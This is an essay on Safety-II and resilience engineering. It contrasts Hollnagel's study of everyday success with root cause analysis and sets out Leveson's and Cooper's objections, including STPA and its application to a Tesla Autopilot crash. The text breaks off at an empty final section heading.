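# Safety-II and resilience engineering: learning from what goes right as well as from failure

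## What failure-focused safety is and what Safety-II proposes

Safety-II is an approach to safety management that the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel put forward in the early 2010s. Most organisations that run hazardous work judge their safety by how rarely something goes wrong, and they learn mainly by investigating failures. Hollnagel called this Safety-I. He proposed that organisations should also study how the same work succeeds, which it does nearly all the time, and should define safety by that success. The idea came out of resilience engineering, which studies how organisations and technical systems keep working by adjusting before, during and after disturbances. Hollnagel and his co-authors wrote about it first for air traffic management and then for health care.

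### How failure-focused safety works

The vocabulary varies from one industry to the next. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) quotes an international standard that defines an incident as an occurrence at work that could or does result in injury or ill health, and an accident as an incident in which someone is actually harmed. A near miss is an incident that harmed nobody but might have. *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses "incident" more narrowly, for near misses and dangerous circumstances, such as untrained nurses handling heavy patients, but not for accidents. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) prefers "incident" for everything because, according to its *Incident Investigation*, "accident" suggests to many people a random event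 that nobody could have prevented. In health care, harm that comes from treatment is usually called an adverse event.

Most of the work discussed here takes place in sociotechnical systems, in which people, equipment and organisation depend on one another. In an intensive care unit, for example, results depend on nurses, infusion pumps, staffing rotas and written protocols together. Eric Trist, Ken Bamforth and Fred Emery coined the term "sociotechnical system" from their studies of English coal mines.

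Failure-focused safety management starts when something goes wrong or someone spots a hazard. Investigators look for the causes, and managers remove them or put barriers in their way. Hollnagel calls this "find and fix". The standard tool is root cause analysis (RCA), a structured investigation that traces an adverse event back to underlying, correctable causes. OSHA's *The Importance of Root Cause Analysis During Incident Investigation*, a 2016 fact sheet, defines a root cause as a fundamental, system-related reason for an incident that points to system failures an employer can correct.

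A simple version is to ask "why?" about five times. In the worked example in OSHA's *Conduct Incident Investigations*, a draft worksheet for employers, a worker sprains an ankle after slipping on an oily puddle. The oil had seeped out of a compressor motor. The motor had a leak that nobody noticed, because nobody inspected the compressor regularly. Nobody inspected it because management had cut the maintenance budget and told the maintenance staff to look after production equipment only. An investigator who stopped at the puddle would have someone mop the floor and would tell the worker to be more careful, but the compressor would keep leaking. An investigator who reached the fifth answer would call for regular inspection and the money to pay for it, which should prevent other leaks as well.

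The same slip on oil appears in OSHA's fact sheet, which gives the root cause as the lack of an effective programme of inspection and repair, and in the British guide, which lists poor supervision and a management without commitment to health and safety among the underlying failings. These answers are all sensible but different, and which one an investigator reaches depends on when they stop asking questions. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper for health care, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) remark drily that people trace effects back until they reach the root cause or run out of time and money.

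Under Health and Safety Executive guidance, a finding that operator error was the sole cause is rarely acceptable, but investigators have often fallen short of this standard. In a review for radiation oncology, Wong and Pawlicki report that root cause analyses in health care quite commonly stopped at a human error without asking what lay behind it. They also report that practitioners tended to settle for one cause or a few, a habit known as "root cause seduction".

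A method of this kind relies on an accident model, a general picture of how accidents happen. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of industrial safety, published a model that pictured an accident as a row of five falling dominoes: the person's social environment and ancestry, a fault of the person, an unsafe act or condition, the accident itself, and the injury. In this model, removing one domino prevents the injury.

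In 1990 the British psychologist James Reason proposed another model, the Swiss cheese model. Each slice stands for one of an organisation's defences, from management decisions to checklists. The holes stand for weaknesses, which include active failures by frontline staff and latent conditions such as poor equipment design or gaps in training. The holes open, close and shift, and an accident happens when they line up through every slice. Reason moved much of the attention from the worker to the organisation, but analysts who use his model still work backwards from the harm to whatever was defective.

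### Hollnagel's two definitions

Hollnagel defines Safety-I as a condition in which as few things as possible go wrong. The label is his, not one chosen by the people whose practice it describes. In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel (2016) attributes to them a "hypothesis of different causes", that failures come from malfunctions, while successes come from everything, including people, working as it should. Under this definition, an organisation measures safety by counting harmful events. Hollnagel objects that an organisation with a perfect record then has nothing to count, and that it studies safety only through the occasions when safety was missing.

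Safety-II is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. Hollnagel holds that work goes well because people adjust what they do to the circumstances, and that the same adjustments occasionally combine to produce a failure. He calls the ordinary differences in how people do a task from one occasion to the next "performance variability". On this view, someone investigating how a ward gave the wrong drug would begin with how the ward gives the right drug on other days.

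Hollnagel and colleagues set the two approaches side by side, in substance as follows.

| | Safety-I | Safety-II |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | As few things as possible go wrong | As many things as possible go right |
| Management | Responds to events and to unacceptable risks | Tries continuously to anticipate events |
| People | Mainly a liability or hazard | A resource that the system needs for flexibility |
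| Investigation | Identifies the causes of a failure | Establishes how things usually go right, as a basis for explaining the failure |
| Risk assessment | Looks for possible causes of failure and their likelihood | Looks for conditions in which variability becomes hard to monitor or control |

The second definition covers more than safety in the ordinary sense. In a hospital, an acceptable outcome includes a patient getting the right treatment on time as well as a patient coming to no harm. The authors accept this and treat spending on Safety-II as an investment in productivity, which improves everyday work even if no accident was ever going to happen. That probably makes the proposal easier to sell to a finance director. It also makes the proposal harder to test as a safety measure, since an organisation can get better at its everyday work without hurting fewer people.

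### From Söderköping to the white papers

Resilience engineering began partly as a complaint about hindsight. David Woods, an American researcher on how people work with complex technology, and Hollnagel wrote in *Prologue*, the opening of the field's first book, that hindsight had often, "some might say always", dominated efforts to improve safety, in both research and practice. Their group held its first symposium in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004, and its second in Juan-les-Pins, France, in November 2006. Sweden's civil aviation authority and nuclear inspectorate sponsored the first symposium, and 21 papers from it make up the book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, according to *Resilience Engineering*, Evans's (2006) review for a Royal Aeronautical Society group. Hollnagel and Woods edited the book with Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who later became one of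 Safety-II's sharpest critics.

The meaning of "resilience" widened over the next few years. At first it mostly meant staying in a stable state or returning to one. By the time of the *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium* (Presses des Mines, 2011), it meant a system's ability to adjust its functioning before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that it can keep operating in both expected and unexpected conditions. A system can show this kind of resilience when there is no emergency, which leads naturally to the idea that routine operation deserves study.

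Hollnagel was using the paired terms by June 2012, when he listed "Safety-I and Safety-II" under the basics of the field in a set of slides, *Resilience Engineering and FRAM Today* (Hollnagel, 2012). In 2013 EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, published *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper he wrote with Jörg Leonhardt, Tony Licu and Steven Shorrock. His book *Safety-I and Safety-II: The Past and Future of Safety Management* came out in 2014. In 2015 he adapted the white paper for health care with Robert Wears, an emergency physician, and Jeffrey Braithwaite, who studies health systems.

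The two white papers share much of their text but start from nearly opposite situations. Aviation had just had its safest year on record, with 75 accidents in 37.5 million flights during 2012, or one in 500,000. EUROCONTROL was concerned that traffic would keep growing and that safety had to improve in step. In health care, estimates of the failure rate ranged from a few per cent to 10 per cent of hospital patients, depending on who counted and how, and Hollnagel and colleagues described the pace of improvement as "glacially slow" after decades of effort. Both papers prescribe the same change, although aviation's record was excellent and health care's was poor. Aviation's record is a little awkward for their argument, because the industry achieved it during decades in which it investigated accidents intensively.

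The terms have since come into official use in England, where the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients. HSSIB's *Safety investigation jargon buster* takes its definitions of Safety-I and Safety-II from the 2015 paper. The jargon buster describes RCA as a "predecessor" approach for isolating the causes of events in simpler or engineered systems.

### Neighbouring schools

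Three other schools share much of this outlook, and people often confuse them with Safety-II. Research on high-reliability organisations, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how some organisations, such as naval aircraft carriers and air traffic control, avoid catastrophe in conditions where one would expect it, whereas Safety-II concerns ordinary work in any organisation. Safety Differently, a programme launched by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, challenges management more. Its aim is for companies to cut back safety bureaucracy and rely on the expertise of the people who do the work. Human and Organizational Performance is a philosophy for companies, concerned with how working conditions shape the way people work. *Safety I and Safety II*, an explainer in the trade magazine Safety+Health, presents it as one way of putting Safety-II into practice.

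The magazine uses an example from the former OSHA official Richard Fairfax, in which a machine without its guard is involved in an incident. Fairfax expects that a company would discipline someone after a Safety-I investigation, whereas under Safety-II the company would ask why the guard was off and whether there was too much production pressure. But investigators following OSHA's own guidance on finding root causes would ask about production pressure too. The example therefore blurs the distinction between Safety-I and Safety-II by contrasting a bad investigation of a failure with a good one. Under Safety-II proper, someone would watch people use the machine on days when nobody got hurt.

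### A combination, and what it has to show

The 2015 paper ends with a call to combine the two approaches, and none of the founding texts proposes that organisations stop investigating accidents. Hollnagel and colleagues write that most adverse events are relatively simple, or can be treated as simple without serious consequences, so the familiar methods are enough for them. They say a growing number cannot be treated this way and need the Safety-II view. Some rules also leave no room for adjustment. Corrie Pitzer, a safety consultant who served in the South African military, gave Safety+Health the example that anyone boarding a helicopter with a rifle must point the muzzle down, because a stray round through the rotor could kill twenty people.

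The paper's call to combine the two approaches is hard to reconcile with its claims that nobody can meaningfully break clinical work into components and that constraining normal work is no way to manage safety. If these claims hold for hospitals in general, it is unclear which hospital events the older methods suit. The paper comes closest to a rule for deciding when it distinguishes tractable systems, whose workings people can follow and describe, from intractable ones, and it places much of health care among the intractable.

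Results would settle the matter, but Hollnagel has been rather general about them. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), the physician Robert Wachter asked him for a health care example of the approach leading to a real improvement. Hollnagel described Australian studies of nurses who must take their computer trolleys everywhere but cannot wheel them into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, and who have found ways around the contradiction. He also mentioned a Swedish pilot study in which staff met briefly every day to talk about their work. He said the benefits of that time would not be measurable within two weeks or two months but would come, and he was sure that patients would become healthier.

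The trolleys are a real problem that an accident investigator might never have found, but Hollnagel did not report any reduction in harm to patients. Testing Safety-II therefore means asking whether studying successful work teaches an organisation anything it could not have learned from its failures, and whether acting on those lessons makes anyone safer.

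## The argument for studying what goes right

Hollnagel built the case for Safety-II over roughly a decade, in the two white papers and in papers, books and slides of his own. It comes down to five premises:

1. Failures are rare, and the same work nearly always goes right.
2. An organisation that defines safety as the absence of failures has nothing left to measure once its safety is perfect.
3. Nobody can fully specify complex work in advance, so the people who do it have to adjust.
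4. Successes and failures come from the same adjustments.
5. An organisation that suppresses variability to prevent failures therefore suppresses successes too.

He concludes that managers should study ordinary work and manage its variability instead of trying to remove it. His argument depends mostly on the claim that success and failure have a common origin, which is also the hardest claim to define precisely.

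### How rare failures are

Hollnagel's usual illustration is one failure in 10,000 events, which leaves 9,999 that go right. Real rates differ enormously. The 2013 white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues puts the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight at 1.4 in ten million. Hollnagel's 2017 slides, *Health Care*, give a rate of about 1 in 2,000 for blood samples in which the blood and the label belong to different patients. The systematic review *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* puts the share of hospital patients who suffer harm at between 3 and 16 per cent.

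Work goes right more often than wrong at every one of these rates, and Hollnagel and colleagues think that is enough to support the principle. But the rate affects how many failures there are to learn from. A large hospital that harms one patient in ten has thousands of failures a year to study, while an airline may go decades without a fatal accident.

Hollnagel and colleagues also argue in the white papers that organisations can learn more from common events than from accidents. Everyday events are hard to notice because people take them for granted, but they are simpler to understand and change than accidents, which are easy to notice but hard to explain and therefore hard to prevent. They would therefore have organisations choose what to study by frequency rather than severity. An Australian body responded to the mislabelled blood samples with 40 recommendations, including 12 about equipment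 and 9 about staff. Hollnagel complains that this kind of safety work teaches an organisation something about what goes wrong but almost nothing about what goes right.

That complaint is fair, but a large number of cases doesn't necessarily provide much information. Someone who watches nurses label tubes will probably have learned most of what there is to learn after the first fifty, and one mislabelled tube may expose a weakness that none of the fifty revealed. The rarity of failure shows that organisations leave a great deal of experience unexamined, but not how much they would learn from examining it.

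### Counting an absence

Hollnagel sees a perfect record as a problem partly because a safety manager who has had no accidents cannot show that last year's spending achieved anything, and so has difficulty asking for more money. In his slides, Hollnagel asks why anyone would track something they want to increase with a number that goes down.

Hollnagel's argument starts from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who called reliability a "dynamic non-event" because people work constantly to produce an outcome in which nothing happens. In a passage quoted in *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021), Hollnagel instead treats the plane landing on time as the event, which an organisation can count if it makes the effort. In *Is safety a subject for science?* (2014), he argues that researchers should likewise concentrate on situations where nothing goes wrong.

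The difficulty is real and statistical. A year without accidents is a valid measurement, but it is weak evidence about the next year. Suppose a department halves its failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. To have an 80% chance of telling that improvement from luck, it would need roughly half a million operations before the change and as many after it, and few departments perform that many.

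Counting successes does not solve this problem. If every operation either succeeds or fails, a success rate of 99.99 per cent is the same fact as a failure rate of 0.01 per cent, so the department still needs its half-million operations. The raw number of successes is a worse measure. Hollnagel and colleagues write that the more acceptable outcomes there are, the higher the level of safety. By that measure, an airport that doubled its traffic at an unchanged accident rate would count as twice as safe, even though it had twice as many accidents.

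An organisation benefits from studying its successes only if it examines how they happened, for instance how much margin people had left or what they had to work around. It then has to decide what counts as going well. Haavik reports, without taking sides, a criticism that Safety-II's advocates define success too loosely, and that Safety-II reverts to Safety-I as soon as success is given boundaries. Staying within those boundaries is then success, and crossing them is another kind of failure to count.

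### Why people have to adjust

Hollnagel says that failure-focused safety assumes systems are decomposable and bimodal. A system is decomposable if it can be understood by taking it apart, as an engineer might take apart a CT scanner. It is bimodal if each component either works or does not, like a light bulb. He accepts both assumptions for machines but not for people and organisations. A nurse's performance, for example, varies somewhat from day to day rather than either working or failing.

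Hollnagel thinks people must adjust mainly because their work is hard to describe fully. In *From protection to resilience*, Hollnagel (2008) calls a system tractable if people know the principles by which it works, can describe it without too much detail, can do so fairly quickly, and can finish before the system changes. He considers the last condition the most important. An intractable system does not meet these conditions. It is also underspecified, which means that nobody can write instructions for every situation that will come up, so the people who work in it have to work out the rest themselves.

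The 2015 white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues notes that a clinical guideline on headache or asthma can run to fifty pages or more, and that an emergency department doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time to treat anybody. It adds that some publicly funded health systems technically have more than 2,000 policies in force.

People also adjust because they are short of time. They can rarely be both efficient and thorough, so they keep giving up some of one for the other, which Hollnagel calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO). AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of his book on the subject, repeats his example of a bird that must put its head down to find food and lift it to look out for predators. A radar operator identifying an approaching object is in a similar position, since either a wrong answer or waiting to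 be sure might be fatal. When information arrives faster than people can use it, they skip some of it, take in the rest less precisely, put off responding until there is a lull, or ignore whole categories.

Hounsgaard (2018) lists the rules of thumb that people use to save time, such as "It looks fine" and "It is not really important". Hollnagel (2010) warns that too much thoroughness may leave no time to act, and that too much efficiency leads to badly prepared or wrong actions. He told PSNet that the trade-off between thoroughness and efficiency also applies over time, because people who are thorough now can be efficient later.

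*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) gives more concrete evidence. Mechanics who service aircraft between flights may have half an hour to deal with many problems, and the right tools or parts may be somewhere else. Their supervisors take a signature on the paperwork to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite these obstacles. Aircraft carriers, which have a remarkable safety record, took on heavier and more capable aircraft with no manual for fitting them into existing routines.

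Hollnagel's favourite proof that trade-offs are necessary is work-to-rule, a mild form of strike in which workers slow the work down by following every regulation to the letter. This proves that trade-offs are necessary for output, but not that the rules were dangerous. Dekker gives a better example, the Mann Gulch wildfire of 1949, where the firefighters who died were the ones who obeyed the instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

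People do need to adjust, but how much depends on the work. In the 2015 paper, Hollnagel and colleagues themselves class aviation, mining and manufacturing as tractable, with little need for adjustment, although the 2013 paper describes air traffic management as intractable. Haavik observes that intractability in Hollnagel's sense concerns what people know about a system. If that is right, an industry can make its work more tractable by describing it better or by standardising it until a description fits. Commercial aviation, which Dekker says people often cite as the prime example of how standardisation improves safety, may be tractable partly because the industry spent decades making it so.

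The term "variability" also covers more than the argument needs. Hollnagel lists five sources of it: the limits of body and mind, such as fatigue; people's ingenuity and dislike of monotony; colleagues' expectations; the state of the organisation; and surroundings such as heat and noise. Only some of these produce what could usefully be called adjustments. Hollnagel counts it as performance variability both when a pharmacist adapts to a late delivery by changing the order of two tasks and when a tired pharmacist misreads a label at four in the morning. Of these, complex work requires only the reordering, and a hospital would lose nothing if shorter night shifts led to fewer misread labels.

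### A common origin for success and failure

Hollnagel attacks a belief he calls the "causality credo". In his 2017 slides it has three steps: adverse outcomes happen because something has gone wrong, people can find and treat the causes, and all accidents are therefore preventable. The credo goes with the "hypothesis of different causes", the idea that failures and successes have different causes, which Hollnagel rejects in *The ETTO Principle*. He likes to quote David Woods, who said that "failures are the flip side of successes". For example, a doctor who skips a check to keep up with a queue is doing something that usually works, and may have done nothing unusual on the day it ends badly.

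On this account, some failures are emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them from knowledge of the parts or can trace them to a broken part. They occur when several ordinary adjustments coincide and reinforce one another, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance. The conditions that brought the adjustments together may be gone by the time anyone investigates. The 2015 paper gives the example of a nurse with a headache, a doctor whose daughter is getting married, and two departments quarrelling over resources that day. Investigators can only reconstruct such causes, and managers cannot eliminate them. Hollnagel and colleagues think managers may still be able to control the conditions that gave rise to them, provided they understand how people normally do the work.

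The same people, with the same habits and under the same pressures, produce both successes and failures. But the examples do not support the stronger claim that nothing about the way they worked distinguishes the operations that fail. If harm follows when a headache coincides with a wedding and a quarrel, that combination distinguishes the failed operation from the successful ones, however ordinary each element was. Emergent outcomes still have causes, though these are hard to find and harder to predict. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that people can explain emergent outcomes, though in a different way, and they include among their premises that some adverse outcomes come from failures and malfunctions.

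Whether a given adjustment occurs more often before failures than before successes is an empirical question. Dekker argues that departures from procedure may be proportionally as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. He mentions research for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. If pilots deviate equally often on flights that land safely, that finding does not explain why the accidents happened. The researchers chose their cases by the outcome they wanted to explain, a mistake social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable.

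### A shortcut in a million operations

Suppose that staff carry out an operation 1,000,000 times and it fails 100 times. Investigators look into all 100 failures and find that somebody took a particular shortcut in 80 of them. To tell whether failure is more common when people take the shortcut, the investigators also need to know how often people took it in the 999,900 operations that succeeded, but they have no records of those.

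| Share of successes that used the shortcut | Failure rate with the shortcut | Failure rate without it | Failures per million if everyone gave it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 20% | 0.04% | 0.0025% | 25 |
| 95% | 0.0084% | 0.04% | 400 |

If staff used the shortcut in 80 per cent of the successes, they failed 80 times in 800,000 operations with it and 20 times in 200,000 without it. The failure rate is 0.01 per cent either way, so the shortcut makes no difference. If they used it in only 20 per cent of the successes, the same 80 failures came from about 200,000 operations, and an operation was about 16 times as likely to fail with the shortcut as without it. If they used it in 95 per cent, an operation was nearly five times as likely to fail without the shortcut as with it. If the shortcut itself causes the difference, as the last column assumes, a ban could remove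 three-quarters of the failures, do nothing, or quadruple them, and the investigators would have the same 100 reports in each case.

Someone who studied only the successes would be no better off. They might learn that 20 per cent of successful operations included the shortcut, but they would not know whether 20 per cent of the failures did too, in which case the shortcut would be harmless.

The 20 per cent case also shows that one can conclude little from the fact that a practice usually works. With the shortcut, about 2,500 operations succeed for every one that fails. Hollnagel and colleagues call it a safe bet that something that goes wrong will have gone right many times before. That is true of the shortcut, but it still multiplies the risk by 16.

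The comparison doesn't require watching a million operations, because a random sample of 400 successes would give the share that used the shortcut to within about four percentage points. That is easily enough to tell 20 per cent from 80. Epidemiologists similarly compare people who have a disease with a sample of people who do not. The comparison can still mislead, because staff may behave differently when watched, and if they take the shortcut mainly when they are rushed, the rush may cause the failures.

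Airlines have collected data of roughly this kind. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers watch volunteer crews on ordinary flights. They record the crew's errors and also threats, which the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines as outside events such as bad weather or a mistake by someone outside the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that checklist errors occurred on 26 per cent of the flights in the audits' archive. A classic shortcut is to run through a checklist from memory to save time. An investigator who finds that a checklist error contributed to a crash should therefore bear in mind that about a quarter of ordinary flights have one too.

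The audits also supply what Hollnagel calls the missing denominator, the number of times things went well. According to figures from James Klinect, who analyses the audits, 54 per cent of archived flights met a threat from air traffic control, and crews mismanaged 14 per cent of those threats. Nobody could work out either percentage from incident reports, because they leave out the flights on which the crew coped.

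The archive's evidence on shortcuts is less favourable to Safety-II. The Flight Safety Foundation reports Klinect's finding that flights with more intentional noncompliance also had more mismanaged threats and errors, and more "undesired aircraft states", such as flying too fast or too low. The average number of threats was about the same at every level of noncompliance, so more threats do not explain the difference. Crews who skip checklists may fly less well in general, and an undesired state is much less serious than a crash. Even so, the pattern looks more like the 20 per cent case than the 80 per cent one, and it counts against the idea that departures from procedure are equally common whatever the outcome.

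### How much follows about constraints

Hollnagel draws a strong conclusion and a much weaker one from this, and each white paper contains both. The strong conclusion is that people can't manage safety by constraining normal work, and that trying to do so is counterproductive, because successes and failures come from the same processes. The weaker one is that people can't interpret a failure without knowing how the work normally goes.

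The shortcut example supports the weak claim but does not prove the strong one. A ban backfires, as Hollnagel would predict, when 95 per cent of successes use the shortcut, but it prevents most of the failures when 20 per cent do. The shortcut contributes to both outcomes in each case, so a manager needs to know more than that successes and failures share an origin to decide whether to ban a practice.

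Hollnagel's position is milder than the slogan. In the 2008 paper he writes that constraints cannot manage safety, but also that managers should watch how the system is functioning and "dampen" variability that threatens to get out of control. It is hard to see how they could do that without constraining somebody. He seems mostly to object to constraints that managers apply everywhere and in advance, like the fifty-page guideline. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, disputes his whole picture of how safety engineers work, including what he says about constraints.

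Dekker more usefully distinguishes two mistakes, sticking to a procedure that should be adapted and adapting it badly. In 1998 a Swissair airliner caught fire after leaving New York and crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia. The co-pilot had suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early, but the captain insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire, and all 229 people on board died. Dekker does not simply blame the captain, because the crew did not know how bad the fire was, or whether they could skip the fuel dumping and still land. He argues that if managers press harder for compliance, more people will fail to adapt when they should, and if managers allow leeway without training anyone to use it, more adaptations will fail. To decide how strict the rules should be, somebody therefore has to find out which mistake is more common and more harmful in a particular job.

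Some people who do not advocate Safety-II also support the weak claim. In *Issues in safety science* (2014), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins doubts that resilience engineering offers anything new, but he points out that analysing the causes of one accident does not lead directly to recommendations for preventing the next. Those recommendations need evidence or argument from beyond that accident. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare*, which does draw on Safety-II, recommends that reviewers examine both the incident and how the same process ordinarily works.

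Hollnagel and colleagues slightly overstate even the weak claim when they call understanding acceptable outcomes the necessary basis for understanding adverse ones. When a turbine blade cracks, engineers already know from the design how it should behave, so they do not need to observe healthy blades. No one has a comparable design for a hospital ward at night, so someone has to observe how the work is done when it goes well.

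The weak claim also applies to any investigator who wants to know whether something they found in a failure matters, including one who means to find the cause and fix it. It does not depend on emergence, intractability or a new definition of safety.

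## Objections from Leveson and Cooper

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rejects even the claim that investigators need to know how work normally goes. In a 2026 paper on health care, she writes that she has taken part in many accident investigations and cannot imagine why an investigator would study how things usually go right, since people knew that before the accident. Her main attack on Safety-II dates from 2020. Dominic Cooper separately attacked Safety-II in *The Emperor has no clothes* (2020). He is a consultant who works on behaviour-based safety, in which managers define safe behaviour and observe whether workers follow it. At about the same time, Haavik described the argument over Safety-I and Safety-II as a debate with only one party, the supporters of Safety-II.

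### Whether anyone practises Safety-I

Leveson mainly objects that Hollnagel attacks a straw man. In the 2020 paper, she discusses only his own two books on Safety-II, so as not to blame him for what his followers say. In the first, he writes that accident analysis and risk assessment assume designers could foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson replies that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this. Engineers who believed it and had taken the necessary precautions would put the risk at zero and have nothing to assess. She also objects that he gives almost no examples or citations for the beliefs he attributes to engineers.

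Leveson particularly objects to Hollnagel's description of safety management as reactive. Engineers in American aerospace and defence have developed her discipline, System Safety, since the 1950s. They start with hazard analysis, working out during design how a system could get into a dangerous state, and then change the design.

Her best example is SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy set up after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. It deals with one hazard, flooding that the crew cannot control or recover from. The navy had been losing a submarine in peacetime every two or three years, but in the next 57 years it lost none that was in the programme. At the old rate it would have lost about twenty. That difference is far too large to be luck, although the navy presumably made many other improvements to its submarines over the same period. SUBSAFE relies mainly on certification, audits, training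 and documentation, and investigating incidents is a small part of it.

Hollnagel's description fits workplace safety better than it fits submarines, and Leveson concedes that workplace safety comes closest to it. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. In every country, more than 60 per cent checked compliance with procedures, wrote procedures, audited behaviour and investigated accidents. This supports what Hollnagel says about compliance but not what he says about reacting, since most of the professionals also assessed risks rather than merely waiting for accidents.

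Hollnagel also has a historical argument for the label. He told the Flight Safety Foundation that people came to see human operators as the weak link in system safety, and that the "obvious" solution was to automate their work or demand strict compliance. Leveson answers that engineers keep people in systems because people are flexible, and that the pressure to remove them comes mostly from cost. She points out that the FAA is resisting single-pilot cockpits on safety grounds. She admits, though, that operators have been convenient scapegoats after accidents.

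Leveson herself gives Hollnagel some support. She reprints his table comparing Safety-I with Safety-II and adds a column for safety engineering as practised today. In that column, accidents come from linear chains of failures, and investigators look for the chain and its root cause. Hollnagel describes Safety-I in much the same way, and Leveson rejects this view of accidents too. In 2020 she also wrote that much of the effort in health care had gone into investigating after the fact, with rather unsophisticated techniques.

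Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argues that Safety-I should not be dismissed just because health care strategies adopted in its name often fall short of its original systems thinking. If she is right, a hospital whose investigations look no further than the nurse's actions may need better investigations more than a new definition of safety.

### Safety as a control problem

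Leveson calls her alternative Safety-III, though she says much of it is decades old. The Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel* makes the same point in its title. Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as deaths, injuries or pollution.

A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. A safety constraint limits what the system may do to keep it out of that state. The control structure is the arrangement of people, organisations and machines that enforce the constraints, from a regulator down to a valve. Each controller gives instructions to whatever is below it and needs feedback about the results. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a controller, whether a person or a computer, also needs a model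 of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when that model no longer matches the process.

Leveson argues that a system can be dangerous even when every part of it works. Her example is a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but safe only in the desert. Engineers may therefore make each component more reliable without making the system safer.

Leveson's method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), analysts first identify the losses and hazards, and then draw the control structure. They can then ask how each control action might become unsafe. Dobbe writes that a controller may take a wrong action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

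Leveson's 2026 paper describes a real case in which a patient did not get a drug needed before surgery. A conventional investigation would have given the nurse's omission as the root cause. But the nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation, which was new to the hospital, did require the drug, but nobody had told her. The doctor and nurse did not discuss the drug at the handover, the electronic record did not show whose job it was to give it, and nobody had a procedure for checking. Everyone thought somebody else was giving it. The same thing happened three times before investigators using Leveson's approach found these causes. Their findings pointed to changes in the handover, the record system and the way the hospital introduces new procedures.

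Leveson wants designers to eliminate hazards if they can. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a tube for one treatment to the port for another. A hospital can remove this hazard by buying connectors that do not fit together, but they cost more than using one connector for everything. If it will not pay for them, it can write rules about connecting tubes, which will reduce the mistakes but probably not end them. The least satisfactory option is to rely on staff to notice a wrong connection and undo it before it seriously harms the patient.

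Leveson wants people to be able to adapt, but she argues that designers have to make that possible. Operators need to be able to detect a dangerous state, get accurate information while there is still time, and intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in a basement. The operators were highly trained, but without power they could not tell what was happening in the reactors or do much about it. Her argument is strong against treating resilience as a quality of frontline staff, but weaker against Provan and colleagues, who write that organisations must give people the resources to adapt.

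Leveson agrees with Hollnagel that a safety manager with a perfect record finds it hard to justify spending on safety. She thinks the manager should show which hazards the design has eliminated or brought under control. This seems better than counting successes, because an auditor can check whether two connectors fit together before a patient is hurt. Like Hollnagel, she distrusts counting accidents. She writes that when some organisations rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents, people reported fewer incidents and serious accidents increased.

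Some AI researchers have adopted this approach because it extends the analysis beyond the model. Dobbe applies it to a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that the car could not recognise a truck crossing its path and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe infers two constraints. Drivers must not be able to stop paying attention for long, and if the vision system cannot detect such a truck, drivers should be able to use it only where its errors are not dangerous.

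Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use Leveson's work to criticise much of AI safety research. They argue that tests of a model's safety, bias or alignment are necessary, but describe only one component and cannot establish that a deployed system is safe. They put more weight on how organisations perceive risks, reward staff and assign responsibility. Their evidence comes from past disasters and documented harms. They do not test whether an AI developer that followed their advice would cause less harm.

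### Locked cockpit doors

Hollnagel draws the strong conclusion that managers cannot prevent failures by constraining variability. Leveson offers the locked cockpit door as a counterexample. Airlines require pilots to lock the door to keep attackers out. On a Germanwings flight, the co-pilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson would still keep the rule, because she judges such cases much less likely than the need to keep an attacker out.

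A cockpit door lock that keeps out a hijacker can also keep out the captain, so Hollnagel is right that the constraint can cause harm. Like a ban on the shortcut, it should be judged by whether it prevents more harm than it causes. Leveson shows which risks to compare but gives no figures for either, so she doesn't complete the comparison.

Leveson wants designers to make ordinary variation harmless, and to constrain people where variation would take them outside safe limits. She writes that people usually vary their work for very good reasons, and that engineers count on operators not to follow a procedure blindly when it is unsafe. Pilots still need procedures for emergencies, because someone with twenty seconds before a crash has no time to reason from first principles. Her position is fairly close to Hollnagel's own advice about dampening variability.

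### What success can teach

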